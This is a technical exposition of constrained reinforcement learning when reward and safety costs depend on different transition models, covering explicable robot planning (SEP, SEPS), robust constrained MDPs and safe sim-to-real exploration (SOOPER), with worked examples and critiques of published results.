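Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the Fisher matrices for the states that the current policy visits in each model. The update is a derivation from Achiam and colleagues' bounds, not an established algorithm with test results. If the current policy is feasible, and the algorithm solves the update without the linear and quadratic approximations, Propositions 1 and 2 become

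$$J^1(\pi_{k+1})\ge J^1(\pi_k)-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma_1\epsilon_1}{(1-\gamma_1)^2},\qquad J_C^2(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma_2\epsilon_{C,2}}{(1-\gamma_2)^2}$$

Each bound uses its own model's discount factor and $\epsilon$, so the discount factors can also differ between models. These guarantees are as loose as CPO's.

The update needs a trust region in both models because each bound depends on how much the policy changes in the states that its model visits. If $p=0.01$ in the two-step example, the agent reaches $y$ on 1% of runs in model 1 and on 99% of runs in model 2. A trust region in model 1 alone would allow a large change in $q$ because the agent rarely reaches $y$ there, but $q$ affects nearly every run in model 2.

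A simpler version would replace both trust regions with $\tfrac12x^T(H_1+H_2)x\le\delta$, which keeps the step inside both. CPO's closed-form solution for one limit then applies with $H_1+H_2$ in place of $H$, and the conjugate gradient method still works. This restricts the step more. If the two matrices are equal, the trust region has 71% of its original radius.

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, give a closely related update for robust problems, in which the agent prepares for the worst of several plausible transition models. The worst model for reward can differ from the worst model for the constraint, so they also estimate the two parts of the update under different models. This one-step update may have no solution when the current policy violates the constraint, so their algorithm uses two steps like PCPO's instead.

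Their trust region uses only the reward's model. To compensate, their bounds include a factor $M$, the largest ratio between the frequencies with which any two plausible models visit the same state. In the two-step example with $p=0.01$, $M$ would be about 50. The bounds must also allow for the worst-case models changing as the policy changes, which makes them very loose. With two actions, $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $M=1$, they permit a violation of about 300,000, although the constrained quantity can never exceed 100. The update for two fixed models avoids the looseness caused by $M$ and by the changing models.

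A good local step doesn't guarantee a good final policy. At $p=q=0.5$ in the two-step example, raising either probability improves the value in model 1 and reduces the value in model 2 at the same rate. The policy is already at its limit, so the update stops with a value of 0.25, while a policy with memory can reach 0.75. In other two-model problems, the update could also stop at a policy worse than the best stationary one. CPO isn't guaranteed to find the best neural network in ordinary CMDPs either, so the loss may be smaller in practice than in theory.

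Getting the samples may be a bigger obstacle. A real robot can collect trajectories only in the real world, so the other batch has to come from a simulator of the other model. If that model is a visitor's idea of how the robot moves, somebody has to find out what the visitor believes and build a simulator from it.

An algorithm could in principle reweight the real data by giving each trajectory a weight equal to its probability in the other model divided by its probability in the real one. This requires both sets of transition probabilities, and it fails if the other model allows a transition that never occurs in the real one. If model 2 is real in the two-step example, no trajectory reaches $y$ after taking $a$, so the data contain no successful run for model 1.

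## Methods for objectives that span two transition models

Research on explicable behaviour offers a clear example of a two-model objective. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang describe a robot arm that hands a box to a person at a table. The person expects the arm to put the box within easy reach, but the arm might tip over a cup that stands there. This hardly matters if the cup is empty, but a spill from a full cup could cause an electric shock, and the person may not notice whether the cup is full. The best placement in the person's model can therefore be dangerous under the true dynamics.

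Earlier methods for explicable planning maximised a weighted sum of the robot's return and a score for matching expectations. The weight has the same fault as a fixed penalty, because a high enough score can outweigh a dangerous loss of return. Safe Explicable Planning (SEP) replaces the weight with a limit on how much return the robot can lose.

### Safe Explicable Planning

Let $V_H^\pi(s)$ be the value of a policy in the observer's model, $V_R^\pi(s)$ its value in the robot's model, and $V_R^*(s)$ the best value the robot could achieve. The problem is

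$$\max_\pi\ V_H^\pi(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_R^\pi(s)\ \ge\ \kappa\,V_R^*(s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

The designer chooses $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. With $\kappa=0.9$, the robot may give up at most a tenth of its best return from any state in order to behave as expected. The two models share their states and actions, but the transition probabilities, rewards and discount factors can all differ.

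Hanni, Boateng and Zhang use no separate cost function. They assume that unsafe behaviour earns a low return in the robot's model, so a harmless detour and a small risk of a spill count as equally safe if they lower the return by the same amount. The limit also makes sense only when returns are positive. If the best possible return from some state is −10, then $\kappa=0.9$ requires a return of at least −9, which no policy can reach.

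In an ordinary CMDP, safe starting states can offset dangerous ones. Requiring the limit in every state prevents this, and means that the limit still holds partway through a run. But the objective also covers every state, and the observer may prefer one policy from the doorway state and another from the table state. The solution is therefore a *Pareto set* of policies. A safe policy belongs to this set if no other safe policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

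### Pruning and tree search

SEP considers only deterministic stationary policies. This makes the list of candidates finite, though it leaves out the randomised policies that a two-model problem sometimes needs. A world with 16 states and four actions still has $4^{16}$ policies, or about 4.3 billion, so the planner first discards actions that no safe policy could use. It keeps action $a$ in state $s$ only if

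$$Q_R^*(s,a)\ \ge\ \kappa\,V_R^*(s)$$

where $Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the robot's return if it takes $a$ once and then acts optimally. Suppose the best value in a state is 10 and $\kappa=0.9$. An action worth 8.9 breaks the limit even if the robot makes no further concession, so every policy that uses it is unsafe. The surviving actions can still add up to an unsafe policy, since two concessions of 6% each may together exceed the 10% allowance.

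The exact search starts from the robot's optimal policy. Each step changes the action in one state to one that is no better for the robot, which can't raise the policy's value in any state. Once a policy falls below the limit in some state, all policies further down that branch do too, so the search abandons the branch. The search keeps the safe policies that no other safe policy dominates in the observer's model. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang prove that this finds the whole Pareto set. Their proof shows that any safe policy other than the starting one has some action that the planner could switch back to the robot's optimal choice without making the robot worse off, and repeating the switch traces a path of safe policies back to the start.

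A faster, greedy search also starts from the robot's best policy, but it changes an action only if the new action's value is at least as high in the observer's model and the resulting policy stays safe. It stops when no such change remains. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang state that the final policy is always in the Pareto set, but a small example contradicts this. The robot chooses left or right in state $x$, and $a$ or $b$ in state $y$. In the robot's model, left leads to $y$ at a cost of 5, and right ends the run with a reward of 4.6. In the observer's model, right leads to $y$, and left ends the run with a reward of 0.5. In $y$, the rewards for $a$ and $b$ are 10 and 9.2 in the robot's model, and 0 and 1 in the observer's.

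| Policy | Robot's value in $x$ and $y$ | Observer's value in $x$ and $y$ | Safe with $\kappa=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, $a$ | 5 and 10 | 0.5 and 0 | Yes |
| Left, $b$ | 4.2 and 9.2 | 0.5 and 1 | No |
| Right, $a$ | 4.6 and 10 | 0 and 0 | Yes |
| Right, $b$ | 4.6 and 9.2 | 1 and 1 | Yes |

The greedy search starts at "left, $a$" and gets stuck there, because switching only to $b$ breaks the limit in $x$ and switching only to right lowers the observer's value. Making both switches gives "right, $b$", which is safe and better for the observer in both states. The exact search finds it by passing through "right, $a$". In the cliff worlds described next, the greedy search returned members of the Pareto set, so the failure may be uncommon.

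### What the search costs

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang tested both searches on a laptop. In the cliff worlds, the robot can walk along a cliff edge without slipping, but the observer thinks it might fall. In the wumpus world, the robot collects coins in a cave while a monster chases it, and the observer wrongly believes the robot's own moves are unreliable.

| World | $\kappa$ | Exact search: policies evaluated | Time (minutes) | Size of Pareto set | Greedy search: policies evaluated | Time (minutes) |
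|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff, 16 states | 1.00 | 256 | 0.3 | 1 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Small cliff, 16 states | 0.90 | 149,000 | 90.3 | 3 | 19 | 0.01 |
| Small cliff, 16 states | 0.85 | 274,000 | 164.2 | 3 | 19 | 0.01 |
| Large cliff, 301 states in 10 groups | 0.90 | 2,060 | 25.0 | 2 | 27 | 0.4 |
| Wumpus, 2,116 states in 15 groups | 0.90 | 729 | 42.1 | 197 | 5 | 0.2 |

Pruning helps most when the limit is strict. In the small cliff world, it cut the exact search from 8,448 policies to 256 at $\kappa=1$, but only from about 169,000 to 149,000 at $\kappa=0.9$. For the two larger worlds, the researchers grouped states by hand-picked features and made the robot take the same action throughout each group. The guarantees then hold only if the states in a group require the same action. Even with grouping, the paper warns of a "policy explosion" in complex domains. A robot with continuous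 joint angles also has no finite list of policies to search.

In the cliff worlds, the robot kept some distance from the edge without taking the long detour that the observer expected. The observer was more cautious than necessary in all the simulations, so the limit mainly kept the robot efficient. A test with a real robot came closer to the motivating problem. A user expected a napkin beside her plate, unaware that a vase of water restricted the robot's arm. With $\kappa=0.85$, the robot drove round to the user's side and placed the napkin from there, while with $\kappa=0.80$ it moved the vase out of the way first.

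### Turning the observer's model into a reward

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, move from planning to reinforcement learning. Their method, SEPS, needs neither a list of policies nor a simulator of the observer's beliefs. It builds on an earlier method, Explicable Policy Search, which scores a policy by how closely the trajectories it produces in the real environment match those the observer expects:

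$$E(\pi)=-D_{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_H)$$

Here $p_\pi$ is the distribution of real trajectories and $p_H$ the distribution the observer expects. Writing out the divergence splits the score into two parts. One part is the sum over time of

$$u_H=\log P_H(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)+\log\pi_H(a_t|s_t)$$

where $P_H$ is the observer's transition model and $\pi_H$ the policy the observer expects. The other part is the entropy, or randomness, of the real dynamics and of the robot's own policy. Nobody has to estimate $P_H$ and $\pi_H$ separately. People look at pairs of trajectories and say which one they expected more, and a network learns the *surrogate reward* $u_H$ from their answers.

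All the averages are over real trajectories, so the observer's dynamics now enter only through the reward. Suppose visitors expect the delivery robot in the wet lobby to drive at normal speed 90% of the time and slowly 10% of the time, and think a slide at normal speed has a probability of 0.001. If the real probability is 0.1, driving at normal speed has an average surrogate reward of about −0.80, and driving slowly, which never causes a slide, has −2.30. Normal speed is therefore more explicable. If the real probability is above about 0.32, driving slowly scores better, because visitors would find so many slides stranger than a slow robot. Under the two-model objective, the real slides would not affect the explicability score, because that score is computed with the visitors' model, in which slides hardly ever happen.

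SEPS then treats the robot's own task as a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\ J_{u}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge d_0,\quad J_C(\pi)\le d_1$$

All three quantities use the true transition model. The designer sets a minimum task return $d_0$ instead of weighting task return against explicability. With a weight, the robot could make up for failing at its task by looking predictable.

This is an ordinary CMDP, so stationary policies are again enough and CPO applies. However, SEPS replaces the two-model problem with this one and does not solve the original. For an observer who watches the robot, the replacement may well be the better problem, because it ignores behaviour that would happen only in an imagined world. It does not help a doctor choosing between two published risk models, either of which could be true.

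The replacement also depends on the surrogate reward, which Hanni, Montaño and Zhang assume is given. A poor surrogate would make the robot less predictable, but the separate cost limit would still apply. An error in the surrogate therefore matters less for safety than an error in a learned cost function.

They also drop the entropy terms to avoid choosing weights for them. If visitors expect the lobby on 60% of trips and the corridor on 40%, the full score is highest when the robot matches those proportions. Without the entropy of the policy, the best choice is the lobby every time, a narrowing that Hanni, Montaño and Zhang acknowledge. Dropping the entropy of the dynamics would also make the robot avoid chance events that the observer understands. For example, if the observer knows that an action has two equally likely outcomes, neither outcome is unexpected, but the surrogate reward is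 0.69 lower than for an action with a certain outcome.

### CPO's step with two limits

The minimum return and the cost limit give CPO two constraints at each update. Let $c_0$ be the shortfall from the minimum task return and $c_1$ the excess over the cost limit, with negative numbers meaning room to spare. Let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the gradients of the two. With $g$ as the gradient of the surrogate return, the update is

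$$\max_x\ g^Tx\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_0+b_0^Tx\le0,\quad c_1+b_1^Tx\le0,\quad \tfrac12x^THx\le\delta$$

and the step has the form

$$x=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu_0b_0-\nu_1b_1)$$

As in the case of one limit, $q=g^TH^{-1}g$, $r_i=g^TH^{-1}b_i$ and $s_i=b_i^TH^{-1}b_i$. The new quantity is $t=b_0^TH^{-1}b_1$, which measures how far the two constraints pull in the same direction. If both affect the step, their prices are

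$$\nu_0=\frac{s_1(r_0+\lambda c_0)-t\,(r_1+\lambda c_1)}{s_0s_1-t^2},\qquad \nu_1=\frac{s_0(r_1+\lambda c_1)-t\,(r_0+\lambda c_0)}{s_0s_1-t^2}$$

If $t=0$, the multipliers for the task constraint and the cost limit each reduce to CPO's formula for a single limit. In the other three cases, only the task constraint binds, only the cost limit binds, or neither does. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang derive a formula with $\lambda$ as the only unknown for each of the four cases, then choose the case and $\lambda$ that give the dual problem its highest value.

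For example, take three parameters with $H$ the identity, $\delta=0.02$ and $g=(3,4,2)$. Increasing the first parameter raises cost, which may rise by at most 0.1, and increasing the second lowers the task return, which may fall by at most 0.15. The best step is $(0.1,\,0.15,\,0.087)$. It reaches both limits and uses the rest of the trust region for the third parameter, which affects neither cost nor task return. The formula avoids solving the dual numerically at each update, though that would also be easy because the dual has only three unknowns.

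Conflicts between the constraints are harder to deal with. Bringing the policy back within both limits uses

$$\frac{s_1c_0^2+s_0c_1^2-2t\,c_0c_1}{s_0s_1-t^2}$$

of the step budget $2\delta$. Suppose $s_0=s_1=1$ and the policy is 0.05 over its cost limit and 0.05 short of its minimum return. Correcting either one alone would use 0.0025 of a budget of 0.04. But if most of what raises the task return also raises cost, so that $t=-0.9$, correcting both takes 0.05, which is more than the whole budget.

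SEPS switches to a recovery step whenever the current policy breaks either constraint. CPO does so only when no step in the trust region can bring the policy back within the limit, so SEPS sacrifices explicability more often than necessary. If the policy breaks both constraints, SEPS combines the two recovery steps. In the example, each step alone would reduce its own violation by up to 0.2, but the steps nearly cancel, so adding them reduces each violation by only 0.02. The published recovery formula also has the wrong sign for the task constraint, so as printed it would lower the task return further.

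### Tests of SEPS

The first test used Safety Gym's PointGoal task. The imagined user doesn't know about the hazardous areas but thinks some boxes in the way are fragile. A robot trained only on the task took the shortest path and pushed a box aside. Robots trained on the surrogate reward, or on a weighted sum of surrogate and task reward, avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards, while the robot trained with SEPS avoided both.

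None of the three baselines took the cost into account, so their violations are expected. The paper also reports that SEPS beat them on both task return and surrogate reward, which is surprising because a constrained method can't outperform a fully trained policy that maximises the same quantity without constraints. The baselines used a different algorithm, PPO, and some had presumably not finished learning. The results are averages over three runs, published as curves.

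PointButton gives a fairer comparison, because all three versions of the method had the same cost limit of 2.5. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and the user expected it to press two buttons on the way. SEPS, with a minimum task return of 0.0, pressed only the nearer button, because going to the other would have reduced the task return too much. Without the minimum, the robot pressed both. With a weighted sum of surrogate and task reward instead of the minimum, it pressed the nearer one but also wandered. The results, again from three runs per method, support the claim that the minimum return controls the trade-off, though one pair of limits on one task is too little evidence of how reliably it does so.

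The researchers also had a UR5 robot arm help set a table. The user expected a cup nearby, but a glass stood in the way, which the researchers replaced with an empty plastic bottle for safety. An arm that followed only the user's expectations knocked the bottle over. One trained on the weighted sum picked the bottle up, moved it and then delivered the cup. SEPS gently pushed the bottle aside, which took fewer movements. This test used a small set of preset object positions, so it is better evidence that the formulation suits a real task than that the learning method can control a real arm. In all three tests, the researchers specified what the user expected, so it is still unknown whether people find SEPS more predictable.

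### When either model could be true

In explicable planning, the designer knows that the observer's model is wrong, but in other problems the designer doesn't know which model is right. *Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control with a Baseline Performance Guarantee* (2014) maximises return under one transition model while requiring a minimum return under another. It reports zero duality gap for an enlarged MDP whose states carry an extra label. If the label shows which model applies, the policy can act differently in each, although a real robot has no such label to read. In that case, the result is consistent with the gap of 0.5 in the two-step example.

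A *robust constrained MDP* allows for a whole set $\mathcal P$ of plausible transition models and prepares for the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}J^P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_C^P(\pi)\le d$$

Without the constraint, standard dynamic programming algorithms need only modest changes to solve this problem if $\mathcal P$ is *rectangular*, meaning that the uncertain probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in another (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). With the constraint, reward and cost can have different worst-case models, and both models can change when the policy does.

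### What separate worst cases do to Lagrangian methods

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives an example of a duality gap with only two states and two actions. The same transitions can describe a robot that earns 1 for every step it works in a hall. It can keep working or try to reach a charging point, and an attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The robot earns nothing at the charging point and always returns to the hall on the next step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot has to spend at least 0.8 discounted steps at the charging point.

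The worst-case success probability is 0.8 for reward, because the robot then loses the most working time, and 0.2 for the charging requirement.

| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case charging time |
|---|---|---|
| Never tries to charge | 10.00 | 0 |
| Tries 48% of the time | 7.42 | 0.80 |
| Always tries | 5.81 | 1.53 |

The best stationary policy tries to charge 48% of the time and earns 7.42. The Lagrangian's lowest upper bound is 7.80, at a multiplier of about 2.74, which leaves a gap of nearly 0.4. At that multiplier, never trying and always trying both have a Lagrangian value of 7.80, while the 48% policy has a value of 7.42. No other multiplier makes the 48% policy optimal either. In the earlier vehicle problem, the right policy at least tied with the extremes, so a better algorithm could pick it out. Here, dual ascent would keep switching between never trying and always trying.

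Choosing at random between complete policies closes the gap in this example, as it does with two fixed models. If the robot always tries on 52% of runs and never tries on the rest, it meets the requirement with a worst-case return of 7.80. Varagapriya also notes that restricting a robust problem to stationary policies can lose return, and accepts the loss for simplicity.

Even when the right multiplier is known, finding the best policy is hard, because the reward and the cost weighted by the multiplier are again evaluated under different transition models and can't be combined into a single MDP. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) points out that robust value iteration, the standard method for unconstrained robust problems, therefore does not apply.

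Policy gradient methods can still be used, but they can get stuck. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, construct a problem with only two transition models where the objective and constraint gradients cancel out at a poor policy. The shortfall in the Lagrangian is at least $3\gamma/16$ times the effective horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is at least about 1.7, on a scale where one unit at every step gives a discounted total of 10.

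Kitamura and colleagues proposed avoiding the conflict by following only one gradient at each update instead of adding the two. Their algorithm, stated for costs, sets a target $y$ for the objective and minimises the larger of two amounts: how far the objective exceeds the target and how far the policy violates the constraint. If the larger amount can be reduced to zero, the target is achievable and the procedure is repeated with a lower one. They originally claimed that this always finds a nearly optimal policy.

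An erratum to the paper withdraws that claim. The proof assumed that replacing a set of options with all their weighted averages does not change the value of a certain minimisation. This fails even when the options are −1 and 1. Suppose you choose a number to keep a product small, and an opponent then multiplies it by any number between −1 and 1 to make the product large. The opponent can always make the product 1 if you must choose −1 or 1, but you can make it 0 by choosing 0 if averages are allowed. The erratum adds that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard for robust constrained problems, even when the uncertainty is rectangular. The constraint makes the problem hard, since the unconstrained version has efficient algorithms.

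### Algorithms for uncertain dynamics

Practical methods are either slow or not guaranteed to find an optimal policy. Varagapriya's method is of the first kind. It writes each true transition probability as an observed value plus an unknown deviation within set bounds. For a fixed policy, finding the worst deviation is a convex problem that standard software can solve. Choosing the policy at the same time makes the problem non-convex because it multiplies unknowns together, as in the two-model problem. Varagapriya solved instances about when to replace a machine, with a time limit on the solver.

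*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* does not use multipliers. Roughly, it improves the worst-case return while the worst-case constraint holds, and otherwise works to satisfy the constraint. The paper proves convergence to a nearly optimal feasible policy under certain conditions, at the best known rate only if the plausible models are close together. The NP-hardness result means that no efficient method could guarantee this for every problem, so the proof depends heavily on those conditions. In a grid world, the algorithm stayed within its worst-case limit where a non-robust version could violate it.

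Sun, He and colleagues extend the trust-region approach to neural networks. Before each update, their algorithm searches for the worst transition model for reward by gradient descent on the model's parameters, and then repeats the search for the constraint. Any error in the search weakens the guarantee by the same amount. They tested the algorithm on three small problems, with five runs each, where a second reward had to stay above a threshold:

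| Problem | Threshold | Robust method | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler | 2.5 | Met | Violated |
| N-chain | 6 | Met | Met, but with a lower reward |
| Frozen Lake | 0.7 | Met | Violated |

They then trained neural networks on Point-Gather, one of the original CPO tasks, with the same limit and batch size, and added random noise to the environment. The robust method achieved much more reward than CPO or PCPO and stayed within the limit. Random noise is milder than a worst case, so this result is evidence of robustness to ordinary disturbances but only partly tests the guarantee.

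### From simulator to real robot

Training in a simulator involves two transition models, the simulator's and the real system's, and a small difference between them can greatly change the cost return. Suppose a real robot has a 0.1% chance at each step of getting stuck in a doorway, where it blocks the way at a cost of 1 per step, and the simulator omits doorways. With a discount factor of 0.99, the simulated cost return is 0 and the real one is about 9. The robot would easily meet a limit of 2.5 in training but far exceed it in the building.

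*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that lets the robot keep learning after it leaves the simulator. SOOPER starts with a set of plausible models, such as all those within a known distance of the simulator, and a cautious *prior policy* that meets the cost limit under every model in the set. The set shrinks as data come in.

To judge a new action, SOOPER needs an upper estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. Searching the set for the worst model would take too much computation, so SOOPER uses one central model and adds a penalty to the cost wherever that model is uncertain. SEPS handles the observer's beliefs similarly, in that both methods keep a single transition model and express its disagreement with other models as an extra reward or cost.

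While the robot runs, SOOPER adds the cost so far to the estimated future cost. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the new action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has incurred a cost of 6, and there is no discounting. The robot would take an action with an estimated future cost of 3, but the prior policy would take over if the estimate were 5.

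Between runs, the new policy trains inside the learned model, with a bonus for exploring where the model is uncertain. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover only when it can do better safely. This training problem is an unconstrained MDP, so the method needs no multipliers.

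Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. The penalty that the proof requires is very large, however. Its coefficient is

$$\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ the size of the random noise in the dynamics, $\beta$ the width of the confidence set and $\bar C$ a bound that depends on the largest cost per step. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $n=4$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the coefficient is 5,940. A model uncertainty of only 0.0001 at each step would then add about 59 to the estimated cost return, and the prior policy would be in control almost all the time. A robot that is to learn anything under a limit of 2.5 needs either an extremely accurate model or a smaller penalty than the proof allows.

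Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than other safe exploration methods in experiments on Safety Gym, a second simulated benchmark and real hardware. But it needs a policy that is already safe on the real robot, which users have to obtain from a simulator or past data before learning begins.
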